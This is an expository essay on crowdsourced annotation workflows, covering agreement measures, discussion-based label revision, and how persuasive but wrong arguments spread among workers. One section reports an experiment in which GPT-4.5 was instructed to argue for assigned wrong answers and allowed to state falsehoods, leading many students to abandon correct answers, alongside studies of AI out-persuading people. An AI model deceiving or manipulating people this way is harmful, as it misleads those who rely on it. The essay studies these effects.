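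Depending on the question, the annotators' original answers matched on 34% to 82% of comments. After they corrected errors and accepted compatible answers, the figure was at least 72% for every question. On most questions, most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, and no question had purely disjunct answers on more than 9% of comments. The annotators' answers to all the questions matched completely on only 4% of comments, and about a fifth of comments still had at least one difference that they could not reconcile.

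The annotators judged their own disagreements, and it is more comfortable to call a colleague's answer compatible than wrong. The 47 comments also exclude the most basic dispute, whether a comment is potentially toxic at all, because the annotators already agreed that these comments had a toxic implication. Across all the English comments, agreement on that question was only 0.35 on Fleiss's kappa, which has the same scale as Cohen's kappa but allows three or more annotators.

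Still, the compatible answers are a problem for any workflow that makes workers argue whenever their labels differ. Two annotators who had to agree on one description of the Belgian comment could easily have done so, and Schaekermann and colleagues would have counted the item as resolved. But neither annotator would have been wrong to begin with, so the requester would have paid for a discussion that discarded a correct answer. A form that accepts more than one answer would avoid the dispute.

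## Does more agreement mean better labels?

Schaekermann and colleagues count an item as resolved once everyone in the group gives the same label, even if that label is wrong. Requesters often treat agreement as evidence of quality, which is reasonable if the workers never communicated but much less so if they did.

### Two ways to measure agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two workers give the same label. It flatters workers who use one label most of the time. Two workers who answer "false" at random on 90% of items will match on 82% of them without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

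$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the raw agreement, and $P_e$ is the agreement we would expect if each worker assigned labels at random but kept their own proportion of each label.

In *Beyond the Keyword* (Ibrahim, Bessghaier and colleagues, 2026), two annotators sorted 1,000 Arabic social media posts containing the word *qalaq* ("anxiety" or "worry") into six categories, such as personal distress, political concern and jokes. They agreed on 511 posts, so observed agreement, $P_o$, is 0.511. One annotator put 38% of the posts in the leftover category and the other put 30% there, so by chance they would both choose it for about 11% of posts. Chance agreement across all six categories, $P_e$, is 0.214, which makes kappa (0.511 − 0.214)/(1 − 0.214), or 0.378.

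Percent agreement and kappa are both calculated without the correct answers, so they can rise when accuracy doesn't. Suppose two workers are each right on 70% of yes-or-no items. If they err independently, both are right on 49% of the items and both are wrong on 9%, so they agree on 58%. If the second worker copies the first, they agree on 100%, but each is still right on 70%. Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance but not for copying, so it rises from 0.16 to 1, assuming equal numbers of true and false items and equal error rates on both.

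Low agreement is more informative about accuracy than high agreement. When two workers disagree about an item with one right answer, at most one of them is right, so their average accuracy can't exceed $(1 + P_o)/2$, where $P_o$ is the proportion of items they agree on. For the Arabic posts, that limit is about 76%. High agreement doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy. As James (2026) points out in *Counting on Consensus*, workers may agree because they all followed oversimplified or biased guidelines.

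### Agreement after a discussion

Now let the two independent workers discuss the 42% of items on which they disagree, until they settle every one. If a share $q$ of these discussions ends on the right answer, both workers' accuracy becomes

$$0.49 + 0.42\,q$$

With $q = 0.8$, accuracy rises to 83%. With $q = 0.5$, it stays at 70%, and with $q = 0.3$ it falls to 62%. Agreement is 100% in all three cases.

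Some of the chess groups converged on worse moves. Zhu and colleagues looked at the discussions that increased the share of players choosing the group's most common answer. The group's average score rose in 143 of them and fell in 102.

This is why methodologists restrict what counts as reliability data. Krippendorff, in *Intercoder agreement with ATLAS.ti*, requires coders to work independently, without discussing their coding. If people who share only the written instructions produce the same labels, others can probably reproduce those labels from the instructions. If they have talked, they may agree because of something one of them said, which the next worker won't hear. The sleep technologists' closer agreement after their exchange therefore shows that the panels settled many disputes, but not that a new panel would settle them the same way.

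### What a unanimous group is worth

EM aggregation treats workers' errors as independent once the true answer is known. If three independent workers with 70% accuracy all answer "true", and true and false items are equally common, the probability that they are right is 0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³), or about 93%. If two of the three had switched to "true" only because the first worker said so, the probability would be 70%, but the formula would still give 93%.

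The error then grows because EM estimates workers' reliability from how well they match the consensus. Workers who talk until they agree will match it on nearly every item, so EM will rate them as nearly perfect and treat their shared labels as nearly certain. A requester could avoid this by treating each discussion group as a single worker, or by running EM on the labels workers gave before talking. The second option keeps the statistics sound but discards any corrections workers made after the discussion.

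A simple formula gives a sense of how much evidence dependent workers provide. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two workers' errors. The variance of the average of $n$ workers is then $1 + (n-1)\rho$ times what it would be if they were independent, so they are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent workers. Five workers with $\rho = 0.5$ are worth 5/3, or about 1.7. Twenty are worth 1.9, and no number of them is worth more than two. If everyone copies one person, $\rho$ is 1 and the whole group is worth one worker.

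Labelers' errors can be correlated even if they don't communicate. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. The models worked separately, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of these, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Dawid–Skene EM scored 70.7% on this dataset, slightly below majority vote at 72.0%.

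People who label alone seem to do better. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth between four and six independent ones, depending on the dataset. This probably overstates their independence, because Kohli treated the majority label of 100 annotators as correct. That standard misses any error that most annotators share, and those are the errors that trouble a requester most.

The effective number is also an average over all items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten models with an error correlation of 0.206 are equivalent to 3.5 independent judges, and applies this figure to unanimous votes too. But a unanimous vote may be stronger evidence than that on an easy item and much weaker on a misleading one.

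Discussion can still be worthwhile if it produces more accurate labels than independent voting. A majority vote of five independent workers who are each 70% accurate is right 84% of the time, so if discussion leaves all five with the same answer, that answer has to be right more often than that. When workers already share a mistake before they talk, extra votes add little, and discussion has a lower accuracy to beat. On MicroTalk's hard sentences, voting alone had levelled off at about 64% accuracy. Workers' errors are more independent on ordinary items, so discussion there could remove more of the benefit of voting.

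### Agreeing with an answer one has seen

Zhu and colleagues had the same problem when they trained annotators to label the chess players' messages. The 12 candidates they selected first labeled 34 practice messages alone, then saw reference labels and revised their own. Average agreement with the reference rose from 65.4% to 92.3%. Zhu and colleagues state that the second figure measures how candidates responded to the reference and must not be treated as a measure of independent reliability.

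They also had 12 of the 107 chess dialogues labeled a second time, independently. The table gives kappa at each point.

| What annotators judged | Before seeing the reference | After seeing it | Independent second labeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose of the message | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Whether the writer hedged | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Usefulness as a facilitator's move | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.61 |

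The last column compares two sets of annotators' labels on other dialogues, so it isn't directly comparable with the first two, which compare candidates with the reference. Still, the pattern is plausible. Annotators can identify hedging by a simple rule, looking for markers such as "maybe" or "I think", and agreement on it held up when nobody could see the reference. Usefulness is more a matter of opinion, and agreement on it was much lower without the reference.

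A worker in a one-shot exchange is in a similar position to these candidates. If the worker agrees more with others afterward, they may have learned the rule or merely accepted the answer. The only way to tell is to have them label new items alone.

### Mistakes that nobody disputes

MicroTalk and Cicero start an exchange only when workers disagree. Two independent workers who are each 70% accurate would both be wrong on 9% of yes-or-no items. They would agree on those items, so neither workflow would prompt them to reconsider.

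After the two annotators finished, one of the researchers reviewed all 1,000 Arabic posts and proposed a final label for each, and a second researcher checked every proposal. They changed 120 of the 511 labels on which both annotators had agreed, or 23.5%. If they had reviewed only the disagreements and settled every one correctly, 12% of the dataset would still have had labels they considered wrong.

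That rate should not be applied to other tasks. Of the 120 changes, 96 concerned posts that both annotators had put in the leftover category, for which the guidelines were contradictory. The description of that category mentioned news reports, but another instruction assigned concern about political events to political anxiety. The researchers moved 57 of the 96 posts to political anxiety under a rule about news reports. Outside the leftover category, they changed 24 of 322 agreed labels, about 7%. So most of the hidden errors had a common cause in the instructions, and discussion between the two annotators would not have revealed it because they already agreed on those posts.

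The final labels can't be assumed correct either, so some of the 120 changes may be mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that the reviewers may have anchored on the labels proposed to them or drifted in how they applied the rules. They gave a random 200 of the posts to another annotator, who saw the guidelines but no earlier labels and matched the final label on 60.5%. The match was 75.5% on posts whose final label was recorded as a verified consensus and 43.6% on those recorded as adjudicated. The original annotators had matched the final labels on 55.5% and 63.6% of all posts, so the new annotator matched the final labels about as often as they had.

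A requester who uses disagreement to trigger discussion should therefore also check at least a small random sample of the items on which everyone agreed. If one agreed label in ten is wrong, a sample of 50 will almost certainly include at least one error, and probably enough to reveal a faulty instruction. If only one in a hundred is wrong, a sample of 50 will contain no errors about 60% of the time, but the problem is then less pressing. Ho and Yin's design pairs workers whether or not they disagree, so agreed items also get a second reading, but the requester pays for many conversations in which nobody has anything to correct.

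### Should a split item get one label?

Workers still disagree on some items after reading each other's reasons, but many requesters want a single label. A website has to remove a comment or leave it up, and a LivedIn claim is either supported under the guidelines or not. If each item has one correct label, the minority has probably misread the item or not read it at all, and keeping its labels means keeping errors.

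The opposing view, often called perspectivism, treats disagreement among labels as information. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual practice confuses two senses of "bias". A worker whose rating is far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but may belong to the community a comment is about and understand it better than the others do. Majority vote discards that worker's answer. Fleisig and colleagues also argue that disagreement extends beyond matters of taste, since annotators differ even over whether a picture of a bird counts as a "bird".

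Perspectivists can't use disagreement to catch careless workers if every answer may be a legitimate view. Fleisig and colleagues suggest checking completion times, consistency across related questions, and answers to control items on which nobody could reasonably disagree. They also concede that in most perspectivist work, researchers still test systems against majority labels, because a system usually gives one output and there are few other ways to score it.

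Measuring a spread also takes many labels. If 60% of all possible workers would call a comment toxic, exactly three of five randomly chosen workers will call it toxic only 35% of the time, and all five will agree with each other about 9% of the time. One way to limit the number of labels is to collect extra ones only where a split is likely. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) trained models to find such items among arguments that people had labeled by the values behind them. For example, one annotator linked the argument that a multi-party system would bring in fresh ideas to universalism, while another linked it to achievement and personal security. The best model reached an average F1 of 0.80 at predicting disagreement, compared with 0.51 for random guesses, though the labels came from just four annotators.

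Much of the dispute is about why workers differ, and the reasons they exchange provide some evidence. If a worker switches after a partner points to the rule on national officials, the original split was probably an error, and there is no benefit in preserving it as a difference in perspective. If both workers know the rules and can state each other's case but still disagree, a single label hides their disagreement. Neither inference is safe, because people also give in to end a conversation, and a good reason may fail to persuade because someone explained it badly.

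Discussion also removes the variation in labels that perspectivists want to keep. If one worker persuades the others and a 60–40 split becomes unanimous, only the initial labels still estimate what people outside the conversation think.

### Leaving the decision to the requester

Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) found a way to postpone the choice in *Revolt*. They observed that complete guidelines are hard to write even for simple concepts. When the guidelines have gaps, honest workers fill them differently, and ordinary quality control then rejects some of those workers as careless.

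Revolt is a workflow for finding gaps in a requester's label definitions. Workers first label the items. Where they disagree, they explain their labels, read each other's explanations and group the items by what makes them ambiguous. They don't have to agree on a label, because the requester decides how to label each group. In LivedIn, for example, one group might contain sentences about people who work in a city, and another sentences about students who spend a year abroad. A requester who later wants a broader definition of "living" can relabel a whole group without hiring more workers.

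Revolt groups disputed items so that the requester can decide how to label each group. This is useful when workers disagree about where a category ends, because they have no authority to settle that themselves. It helps less when an item is ambiguous in a way that no other item is, because a group of one saves the requester no effort. Revolt refers items to the requester only when workers disagree, so, like Cicero, it will miss a misreading that all the workers share.

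*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to language models. Six models labeled 6,595 utterances from tutoring sessions using an early draft of the guidelines. Experts then labeled some of the utterances on which the models disagreed most and explained why, and a model used these explanations to rewrite the guidelines. The models' combined labels matched the experts' consensus 64.9% of the time with the new guidelines, compared with 57.8% with guidelines that experts had spent six months revising by hand. The experts' reasons seem to have mattered more than the chance to edit, since guidelines they produced by correcting a model's proposed rules did worse than those built from their explanations.

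### Records that allow a later check

A requester who stores only the final label can't tell a corrected mistake from a converted minority. Four kinds of record make that possible:

- **First and final labels for every worker.** With a few gold questions, these give the correction rate and the misleading rate. They also preserve the original spread. Zhu and colleagues kept 1,057 matched pairs of choices from before and after discussion, which is how they could count the groups that got worse.
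- **All justifications, including those of workers who changed sides.** MicroTalk deletes these, but the software could hide them from later workers and still keep a copy for an auditor.
- **Who saw what, and in what order.** If ten workers switched after reading the same stored argument, the requester has one argument to check and should not count ten separate confirmations.
- **Labels from fresh workers who took no part.** These workers should see the item and the guidelines, but none of the earlier labels.

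If labels from fresh workers match the final labels, other people can reproduce the result from the guidelines. If they don't, the discussion may have led workers to the wrong label, or it may have corrected a mistake that most newcomers make. On the sentence about Bush and his secretary of state, most fresh workers could well answer "false" again. The requester could then show the stored justification to only half of the fresh workers, but someone who knows the rules would still have to decide which half was right.

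## Do persuasive but wrong arguments spread?

A requester who records each worker's first and final labels can count how many workers an argument corrected and how many it misled. In an early prototype of MicroTalk, Drapeau and colleagues were surprised to find that bad arguments had persuaded almost as many workers to abandon a right answer as good arguments had persuaded to abandon a wrong one.

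The researchers also tested better arguments in an experiment on five sentences. Workers labeled each sentence and then read an argument for the other label, selected at random from one the researchers had written together and one a worker had written earlier. Workers switched 46% of the time after reading the researchers' arguments and 20% after reading another worker's, a highly significant difference. Final accuracy was 80% with the researchers' arguments and 71% with the workers', but the evidence for this difference is weaker (p = 0.08).

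The researchers' arguments more than doubled how often workers switched labels but raised accuracy by only nine points, because they were also more persuasive when they defended the wrong label. About the same share of switches went to the right label with either kind of argument (107 switches in total, p = 0.92).

### When corrections outnumber mistakes

If everyone reads an argument for the opposite label, a correction rate of $r$ and a misleading rate of $s$ turn an initial accuracy of $p$ into

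$$p + (1-p)\,r - p\,s$$

Suppose reading others' arguments leads 30% of the workers who are wrong to switch to the right answer, and 15% of those who are right to switch to a wrong one. On a hard item that 40% of workers get right, the exchange corrects 18 workers in every hundred and misleads 6, so accuracy rises to 52%. On an easy item that 90% get right, it corrects 3 and misleads 13.5, so accuracy falls to 79.5%. Accuracy falls on the easy item even though right arguments are twice as persuasive as wrong ones, because nine times as many workers start out right as wrong.

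Accuracy stays the same if gains and losses cancel, so that $(1-p)r = ps$. Dividing both sides by $(1-p)s$ gives the break-even condition:

$$\frac{r}{s} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If workers start at 60% accuracy, right arguments must be 1.5 times as persuasive as wrong ones to keep accuracy from falling. The required ratio rises to 4 at 80% accuracy and 19 at 95%.

The near-equal counts in MicroTalk's prototype therefore mean that the exchange left accuracy roughly unchanged, but workers may still have been able to tell good arguments from bad ones. If about 59% of first labels were right, as in a later experiment, wrong labels must have been about 1.4 times as likely to be corrected as right labels were to be changed to wrong ones.

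The published figures for the test of expert arguments allow a rough estimate of both rates. They imply that about 181 responses followed a worker's argument and 154 followed a researcher's. If both groups started equally accurate and the same share of their switches were corrections, about 64% of first labels were right and two-thirds of the switches were corrections.

| | Worker-written | Expert-written |
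|---|---|---|
| Correction rate | 37% | 86% |
| Misleading rate | 10% | 24% |
| Final accuracy, starting from 64% | 71% | 80% |
| Final accuracy, starting from 90% | 85% | 77% |

On these estimates, good writing multiplied both rates by about 2.3. That helps on hard sentences, but the last row suggests that better-written arguments would do more damage on easy ones. That row probably exaggerates the damage, since there is rarely a good argument for the wrong answer on an item that 90% of workers get right. The estimates are also uncertain because they depend on the nine-point difference in accuracy, which could be partly chance.

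### Showing arguments only after a disagreement

MicroTalk and Cicero avoid much of the harm from persuasive but wrong arguments because they show a worker an opposing argument only if another worker has chosen the opposite label. On an easy item, most workers who answer correctly never see an argument for the wrong label.

Suppose the software pairs workers at random and lets them exchange arguments only if their labels differ. A wrong worker then has a chance $p$ of meeting a right one, and a right worker has a chance $1-p$ of meeting a wrong one. The change in accuracy is

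$$(1-p)\,p\,r - p\,(1-p)\,s = p(1-p)(r-s)$$

The exchange now helps whenever right arguments are more persuasive than wrong ones, however accurate the workers were at the start. With the rates of 30% and 15%, accuracy on the easy item rises from 90% to 91.4% instead of falling to 79.5%. The drawback is that accuracy on the hard item rises only from 40% to 43.6%, because many wrong workers are paired with someone who shares their mistake.

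Stored arguments offer less protection than pairs, since one wrong argument can reach many readers. Suppose ten workers, nine of them right, go through MicroTalk's procedure with the same rates. If the wrong worker comes last, nobody reads the wrong argument, and that worker reads a right one and has a 30% chance of correcting the label. If the wrong worker comes first, all nine others read the wrong argument, which misleads 1.35 of them on average, and the first worker never gets to reconsider. Averaged over the ten possible positions, the exchange reduces the number of correct labels by about a quarter of a label, compared with about one label if all ten workers were shown an opposing argument.

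### Choosing readers by how they write

Drapeau and colleagues hoped to find "discerning workers", who would accept good arguments and resist bad ones. They first tried questions from the Law School Admission Test, with inconsistent results. Selecting workers who wrote long justifications worked better, but they doubted that it would carry over to other tasks. They settled on the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which estimates how many years of US schooling a reader needs to follow a text:

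$$0.39\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

A worker counted as discerning if at least four of their five justifications on the gold questions scored above the median.

The formula measures the length of sentences and words, not logic. "He was president" scores about grade 5, and the good argument about Bush's secretary of state scores about grade 14. But the misleading argument that Bush might have led the other country in the negotiations also scores high, at about grade 12. The filter can still work if people who write elaborate sentences also read carefully, but that is a guess that needs testing.

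Discerning workers were right 78% of the time after reconsidering, compared with 71% for all workers, so the filter reduced error by about a quarter, from 29% to 22%. Drapeau and colleagues credit the filter with a 41% reduction, but that figure compares the discerning workers' final labels with their own first labels, so it includes the whole benefit of the exchange.

They also applied the filter after the experiment, when they could see which workers had done well. A test of the improvement gave p = 0.026, but it did not account for the other filters they had tried or the choice of cutoff. Accuracy after reconsidering generally rose as the cutoff became stricter, which is somewhat reassuring because a lucky choice of one cutoff wouldn't produce that pattern.

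The filter's failure in Cicero's pilots would make sense if the original result had been partly luck. But Chen and colleagues don't explain how they judged the quality of the work. If they looked mainly at first labels, which the filter barely affected in MicroTalk either, they could have missed a real benefit.

A requester could instead test directly whether workers resist bad arguments, by showing them wrong arguments on gold questions they have just answered correctly. A worker who is misled by 15% of wrong arguments would resist five in a row 44% of the time, while one who is misled by 50% would do so only 3% of the time. The test would also have to include right arguments on questions the worker got wrong, or it would select stubborn people.

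### Rules, training and bonuses

Cicero's named rules make arguments easier to check, but two workers who know a rule can still disagree about whether it fits a sentence. Chen and colleagues quote a chat where the rule on national officials was at issue. One worker argued that Erdogan's government was affiliated with Turkey, and the partner replied that the sentence might be about one of Turkey's allies. Citing a rule by name may even make a wrong argument more convincing.

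Cicero addresses the problem more directly by training workers to judge justifications. But every worker in the comparison took the training, so nobody knows whether it reduced how often justifications misled them.

The word puzzles at least show that the misleading rate can be very low. Only one final answer was wrong, so at most one of the 56 initially correct answers became wrong, and workers corrected at least 27 of the 28 initially wrong ones. But the nature of the puzzles, or the bonus for a correct final answer, could explain this just as well as the training.

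A bonus for the right final answer gives workers a reason to accept good arguments and resist bad ones. But the requester needs an answer key to pay it, so outside an experiment the bonus can depend only on hidden gold questions. Bonuses for agreement, like the one Schaekermann and colleagues ended up paying, need no answer key but are much riskier, because a group earns the same money whether the member who gives in was right or wrong.

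Drapeau and colleagues suggested that future versions pay workers for convincing arguments. Their test of expert arguments is a reason for caution, because the more convincing arguments seem to have raised both rates.

### Two against one

Workers may also give up a right answer because they are outnumbered. Schaekermann and colleagues looked for this in 136 groups in which two workers disagreed with a third. They compared how often the group adopted the original majority's label with how often it did not, and found no significant difference (p = 0.44). They concluded that their workflow discourages groupthink, meaning a tendency to go along with the original majority.

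The test can't support that conclusion, because "anything else" includes groups that failed to agree as well as groups that the dissenter persuaded. The published statistic is compatible with 63 groups adopting the majority's label and 73 not adopting it. The table shows how much the outcomes in those 73 could vary.

| Groups that stayed unresolved | Groups that the dissenter won over | Majority's share of resolved items |
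|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73 | 46% |
| 40 | 33 | 66% |
| 65 | 8 | 89% |

The test gives the same result for the first and last rows, even though the dissenter almost never prevails in the last row. Schaekermann and colleagues published their data, so a three-way count should be possible.

An even split would not be the right benchmark anyway. Suppose workers label independently, are each right with probability $p$, and split two to one. The probability that the pair is right is

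$$\frac{3p^2(1-p)}{3p^2(1-p)+3p(1-p)^2} = p$$

If workers are right 70% of the time, groups that always found the right answer would side with the original majority 70% of the time. A tilt toward the majority therefore does not prove groupthink, and on such items the absence of a tilt would mean that discussion had often led groups to the wrong answer. A better test would use items with known answers and compare how often lone dissenters prevail when they are right and when they are wrong. It would also need a comparison group. The 26 workers who saw the votes without discussing them were too few to provide one.

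The nonsignificant result is also imprecise. If 63 of 136 groups adopted the majority's label, the 95% confidence interval for that share is 38% to 55%. The Linda puzzle experiments, in which a vote count without an argument changed nobody's answer, are better evidence about the influence of majorities, though not about labeling. Moral items may be different, since no argument can prove the majority wrong.

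### How one worker can convert the rest

Cicero gives a minority a better chance of persuading others than a single group discussion would, because it keeps forming new pairs. Once a worker accepts the minority's answer, the software can pair that worker with people who still hold the worker's old answer. In one chat about a word puzzle, a worker passed on an earlier partner's argument, explaining that they had first chosen "window" but switched to "bridge" after the partner mentioned the card game.

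Chen and colleagues present this as a way for a right minority to convince the majority. The same process will spread a wrong answer if its argument is more persuasive. Suppose that each discussion has a chance $x$ of ending with both workers right and a chance $y$ of ending with both wrong, and otherwise changes nothing. If discussions continue until everyone agrees, and $x$ and $y$ differ, the probability that a group of $n$ workers with $i$ right members at the start ends up entirely right is

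$$\frac{1-(y/x)^i}{1-(y/x)^n}$$

If only one of ten workers has the right answer, and the right argument wins twice as often as the wrong one, the whole group ends up right about half the time. Under majority vote, that worker would lose nine to one. But a lone worker with a wrong answer is just as likely to convert everyone if the wrong argument wins twice as often. If the two arguments are equally persuasive, the whole group adopts the lone worker's answer one time in ten, whether it is right or wrong.

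In this model, a modest advantage in persuasiveness can decide the whole group's outcome. Cicero's ban on repeat discussions weakens the effect, because the process can stop while some workers still disagree. The requester could also use a record of who talked to whom to see when one person's argument had persuaded a whole group, either directly or through workers it had already persuaded.

### When a language model writes the argument

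A requester could use a language model to generate the opposing argument instead of waiting for a worker to write one. This would be cheap, but it would remove the protection of waiting for a real disagreement. With two possible labels, a model used to oppose each worker's label will generate an argument for the wrong label whenever the worker is right, so on an item that everyone labels correctly, every worker would read a wrong argument.

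Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran experiments close to this situation in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Students answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor" and answered again. The advisor was GPT-4.5, a retired OpenAI model, instructed to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to say false things. Students had answered the first four questions they discussed with great confidence and, in the first two experiments, had been unsure about the fifth.

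The table compares their results with the earlier ones. The last column gives the break-even accuracy, $p = r/(r+s)$. Showing everyone an opposing argument raises accuracy if it starts below this level and lowers it if it starts above.

| Argument | Correction rate | Misleading rate | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linda puzzle, written by participants | 39% | 0% | 100% |
| MicroTalk, written by workers (estimate) | 37% | 10% | 79% |
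| MicroTalk, written by experts (estimate) | 86% | 24% | 79% |
| GPT-4.5, first conversation, student confident | 84% | 57% | 60% |
| GPT-4.5, last conversation, student unsure | 76% | 82% | 48% |

The tasks differ too much to support a ranking of authors, and the zero for the Linda puzzle comes from only 19 workers. Still, the model's arguments were very persuasive for both right and wrong answers. On questions that students felt sure about, arguments for the right answer were clearly more persuasive. When students were unsure, arguments for wrong answers did slightly better, but the difference was not significant. Requesters would most want to use arguments on items that workers are unsure about.

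In a third experiment, the last question for each of 420 students was one they had already answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. The model always argued for the wrong answer. After a conversation, 42% of students gave up their right answer, compared with 17% after a single line that gave the model's answer without reasons. The argument therefore accounted for much of the switching, just as a good argument accounts for much of the improvement on the Linda puzzle.

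Experience with the model helped students only if they learned the correct answer after each question. With this feedback, 21% gave up the right answer when talking with a model that had been wrong four times in a row, compared with 67% when the model had been right four times. A good record therefore made the model's one false argument more persuasive. Without feedback, the model's record made no significant difference. Workers rarely learn the correct answer to ordinary items, so they would be in the same position as the students without feedback.

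The experiment makes the danger look greater than it would be in labeling, because the model was trying to mislead and students couldn't check a claim about physics as easily as a worker can check a LivedIn argument against a sentence and a page of rules. But a requester who asks for arguments for both labels is also asking for a persuasive argument for the wrong one. Jones and colleagues found that people who scored high on a questionnaire about how much they enjoy thinking were the hardest to persuade. A filter based on that questionnaire might work better than one based on reading grade, although people who resist false arguments may resist true ones too.

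An explanation can change a label even if it isn't meant to persuade. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants switched 42.9% of the time when an AI system disagreed with their first choice. A written explanation of which features had mattered multiplied the odds of switching by 6.5, compared with no explanation. People who already knew more about AI were less affected by the explanation. These figures count all switches, whether or not they were corrections, so they don't show whether people used the explanations well.

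Labeling studies have found that model output also makes people's labels more alike. In *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), people who saw a model's explanations agreed more with its labels and with each other. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports that annotators shifted toward the labels a model suggested. In one category, the label used least without suggestions became nearly five times as common with them. A requester who judged such a workflow by agreement would think it had improved the data.

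One possible defence is to show arguments from both sides. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 participants difficult questions on which a version of GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. All participants could talk to the model, and half first read its arguments for both answers. Reading both sides made participants more accurate on questions the model got wrong, but not overall. The arguments may have made people trust the model less when it was right.

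Another defence is to hide the model's output until the annotator has given a first label, as *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes for a multilingual labeling project. This keeps the first label free of the model's influence, so the requester can measure how much annotators change their labels after seeing the output. It doesn't prevent the output from swaying them, since the students in Jones and colleagues' experiments had also answered before they heard from the model.

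Research on political persuasion suggests that readers may struggle to filter out false claims. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI systems changed opinions on policy more than champion debaters did. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and whether people thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of false claims. Opinions on policy have no answer key, so these results give no correction or misleading rates. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received coaching. Requesters could therefore try a word limit on justifications, which might reduce the misleading rate but could also reduce the correction rate.

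### When workers let a model write for them

Workers may use language models even if the requester doesn't. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones in July and August 2025 and recorded what participants copied and pasted. They suspected 8% of 50 participants on Prolific, a platform popular with academic researchers, of using a model, compared with 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm individual cases, but detection errors can't easily explain such a large gap. Mechanical Turk has since closed, so the Prolific figure is a better guide to what a requester would encounter now.

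*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of researchers about the same problem. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowd workers, 44 said they had seen answers written by a model. The signs they mentioned most often were an AI-like style and unusually fast work. Speed may be a poor guide, since the suspected users in Xu and Malkin's survey took longer than other participants, though the difference was not significant.

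Model-written text is a particular problem for MicroTalk's filter. In Xu and Malkin's survey, the median answer from suspected model users was 31 words long, compared with 12 for everyone else, and human raters found the suspected users' answers more polished and detailed. Yet only 67% of the suspected users passed a simple comprehension check, versus 91% of the others. A filter that favors elaborate writing would probably admit many of the people who read the instructions least carefully.

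Elaborate writing may also be a sign of error in arguments written by models. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) compared the reasons that models gave for their labels of classroom talk. The reasons for correct labels tended to be concise and to point to something in the text, while those for wrong labels were wordier and more hedged. A requester who keeps the most complex justifications could therefore be selecting the worse ones.

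Pasted justifications would also undermine the exchange. MicroTalk treats a justification as evidence that its writer has thought about the item. If the text came from a model, the worker who pasted it may have no view of their own. Several workers who consult the same model may also give similar reasons, and their partners could mistake one source for several. In the researchers' survey, 14 of the 44 who had seen model-written answers had noticed strong similarities between workers' answers.

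Cicero disabled copying and pasting to discourage cheating. When Xu and Malkin did the same on Mechanical Turk, suspected AI use fell to at least 27.5%, but 29.4% of responses were now useless, such as "yes" to an open question. Some participants seem to have switched off the code that enforced the ban. On Prolific, the researchers asked one group of 50 not to use AI, and suspected nobody in it. The group without that request had only four suspected users, so the difference could be chance, but the request is easy to add.

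## Do people revise moral judgments when shown opposing reasons?

Nobody seems to have published a labeling workflow in which crowd workers judge moral items, justify their labels, read an opposing justification and relabel. The closest is *Judgment Sieve*, since calling a comment toxic is partly a moral judgment, but its workers discussed and rated items only to produce guidelines for other raters. Unlike LivedIn workers, people judging moral items have no official guidelines to check an argument against, such as the argument that a broken promise is excusable because it helped a stranger.

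The evidence on moral items comes from psychologists, who have used the same steps to study how people reason, not to get better labels. Their participants usually read reasons that the researchers supplied, and nobody could earn a bonus for a right answer.

### Choosing, reading reasons and choosing again

Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, gave participants moral dilemmas with two options. After choosing, participants read reasons for their own choice, the other option, or both. They then rated the reasons and chose again. Those who read only opposing reasons were in much the same position as workers in a one-shot exchange.

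Opposing reasons changed more choices than affirming reasons did, but the effects were consistently small. Participants were more likely to keep their first choice than to change it, whichever reasons they had read. They also rated the reasons for their own side more favorably, whether or not they said that reasons had guided their first choice.

Ahmadi (2019), in *Ineffectiveness of Rational Reasons in Changing Moral Decisions*, repeated the procedure with 765 volunteers from Tehran and its suburbs, using a dilemma about whether to smother a baby, taken from the earlier research. Participants rated seven reasons for their choice, seven against it, or all 14. Two percent switched after reading only affirming reasons, 7% after only opposing reasons, and 5% after both.

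People who read only reasons for their own choice have no new reason to abandon it, so the 2% roughly estimates how many would have switched anyway. If so, opposing reasons changed about five more choices per hundred. By comparison, MicroTalk workers switched 20% of the time after reading another worker's argument about a hard sentence.

Ahmadi also reports that the first choice predicted the final one very well and that adding the type of reasons to the model barely improved the prediction. The second result is weak evidence about whether reasons matter, because opposing reasons push people who chose to smother the baby towards refusing, and people who refused towards smothering. If both groups switch equally often, the overall split stays the same, and a model that doesn't let the effect of the reasons depend on the first choice will find no effect. The switching rates are better evidence,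 and they are also low.

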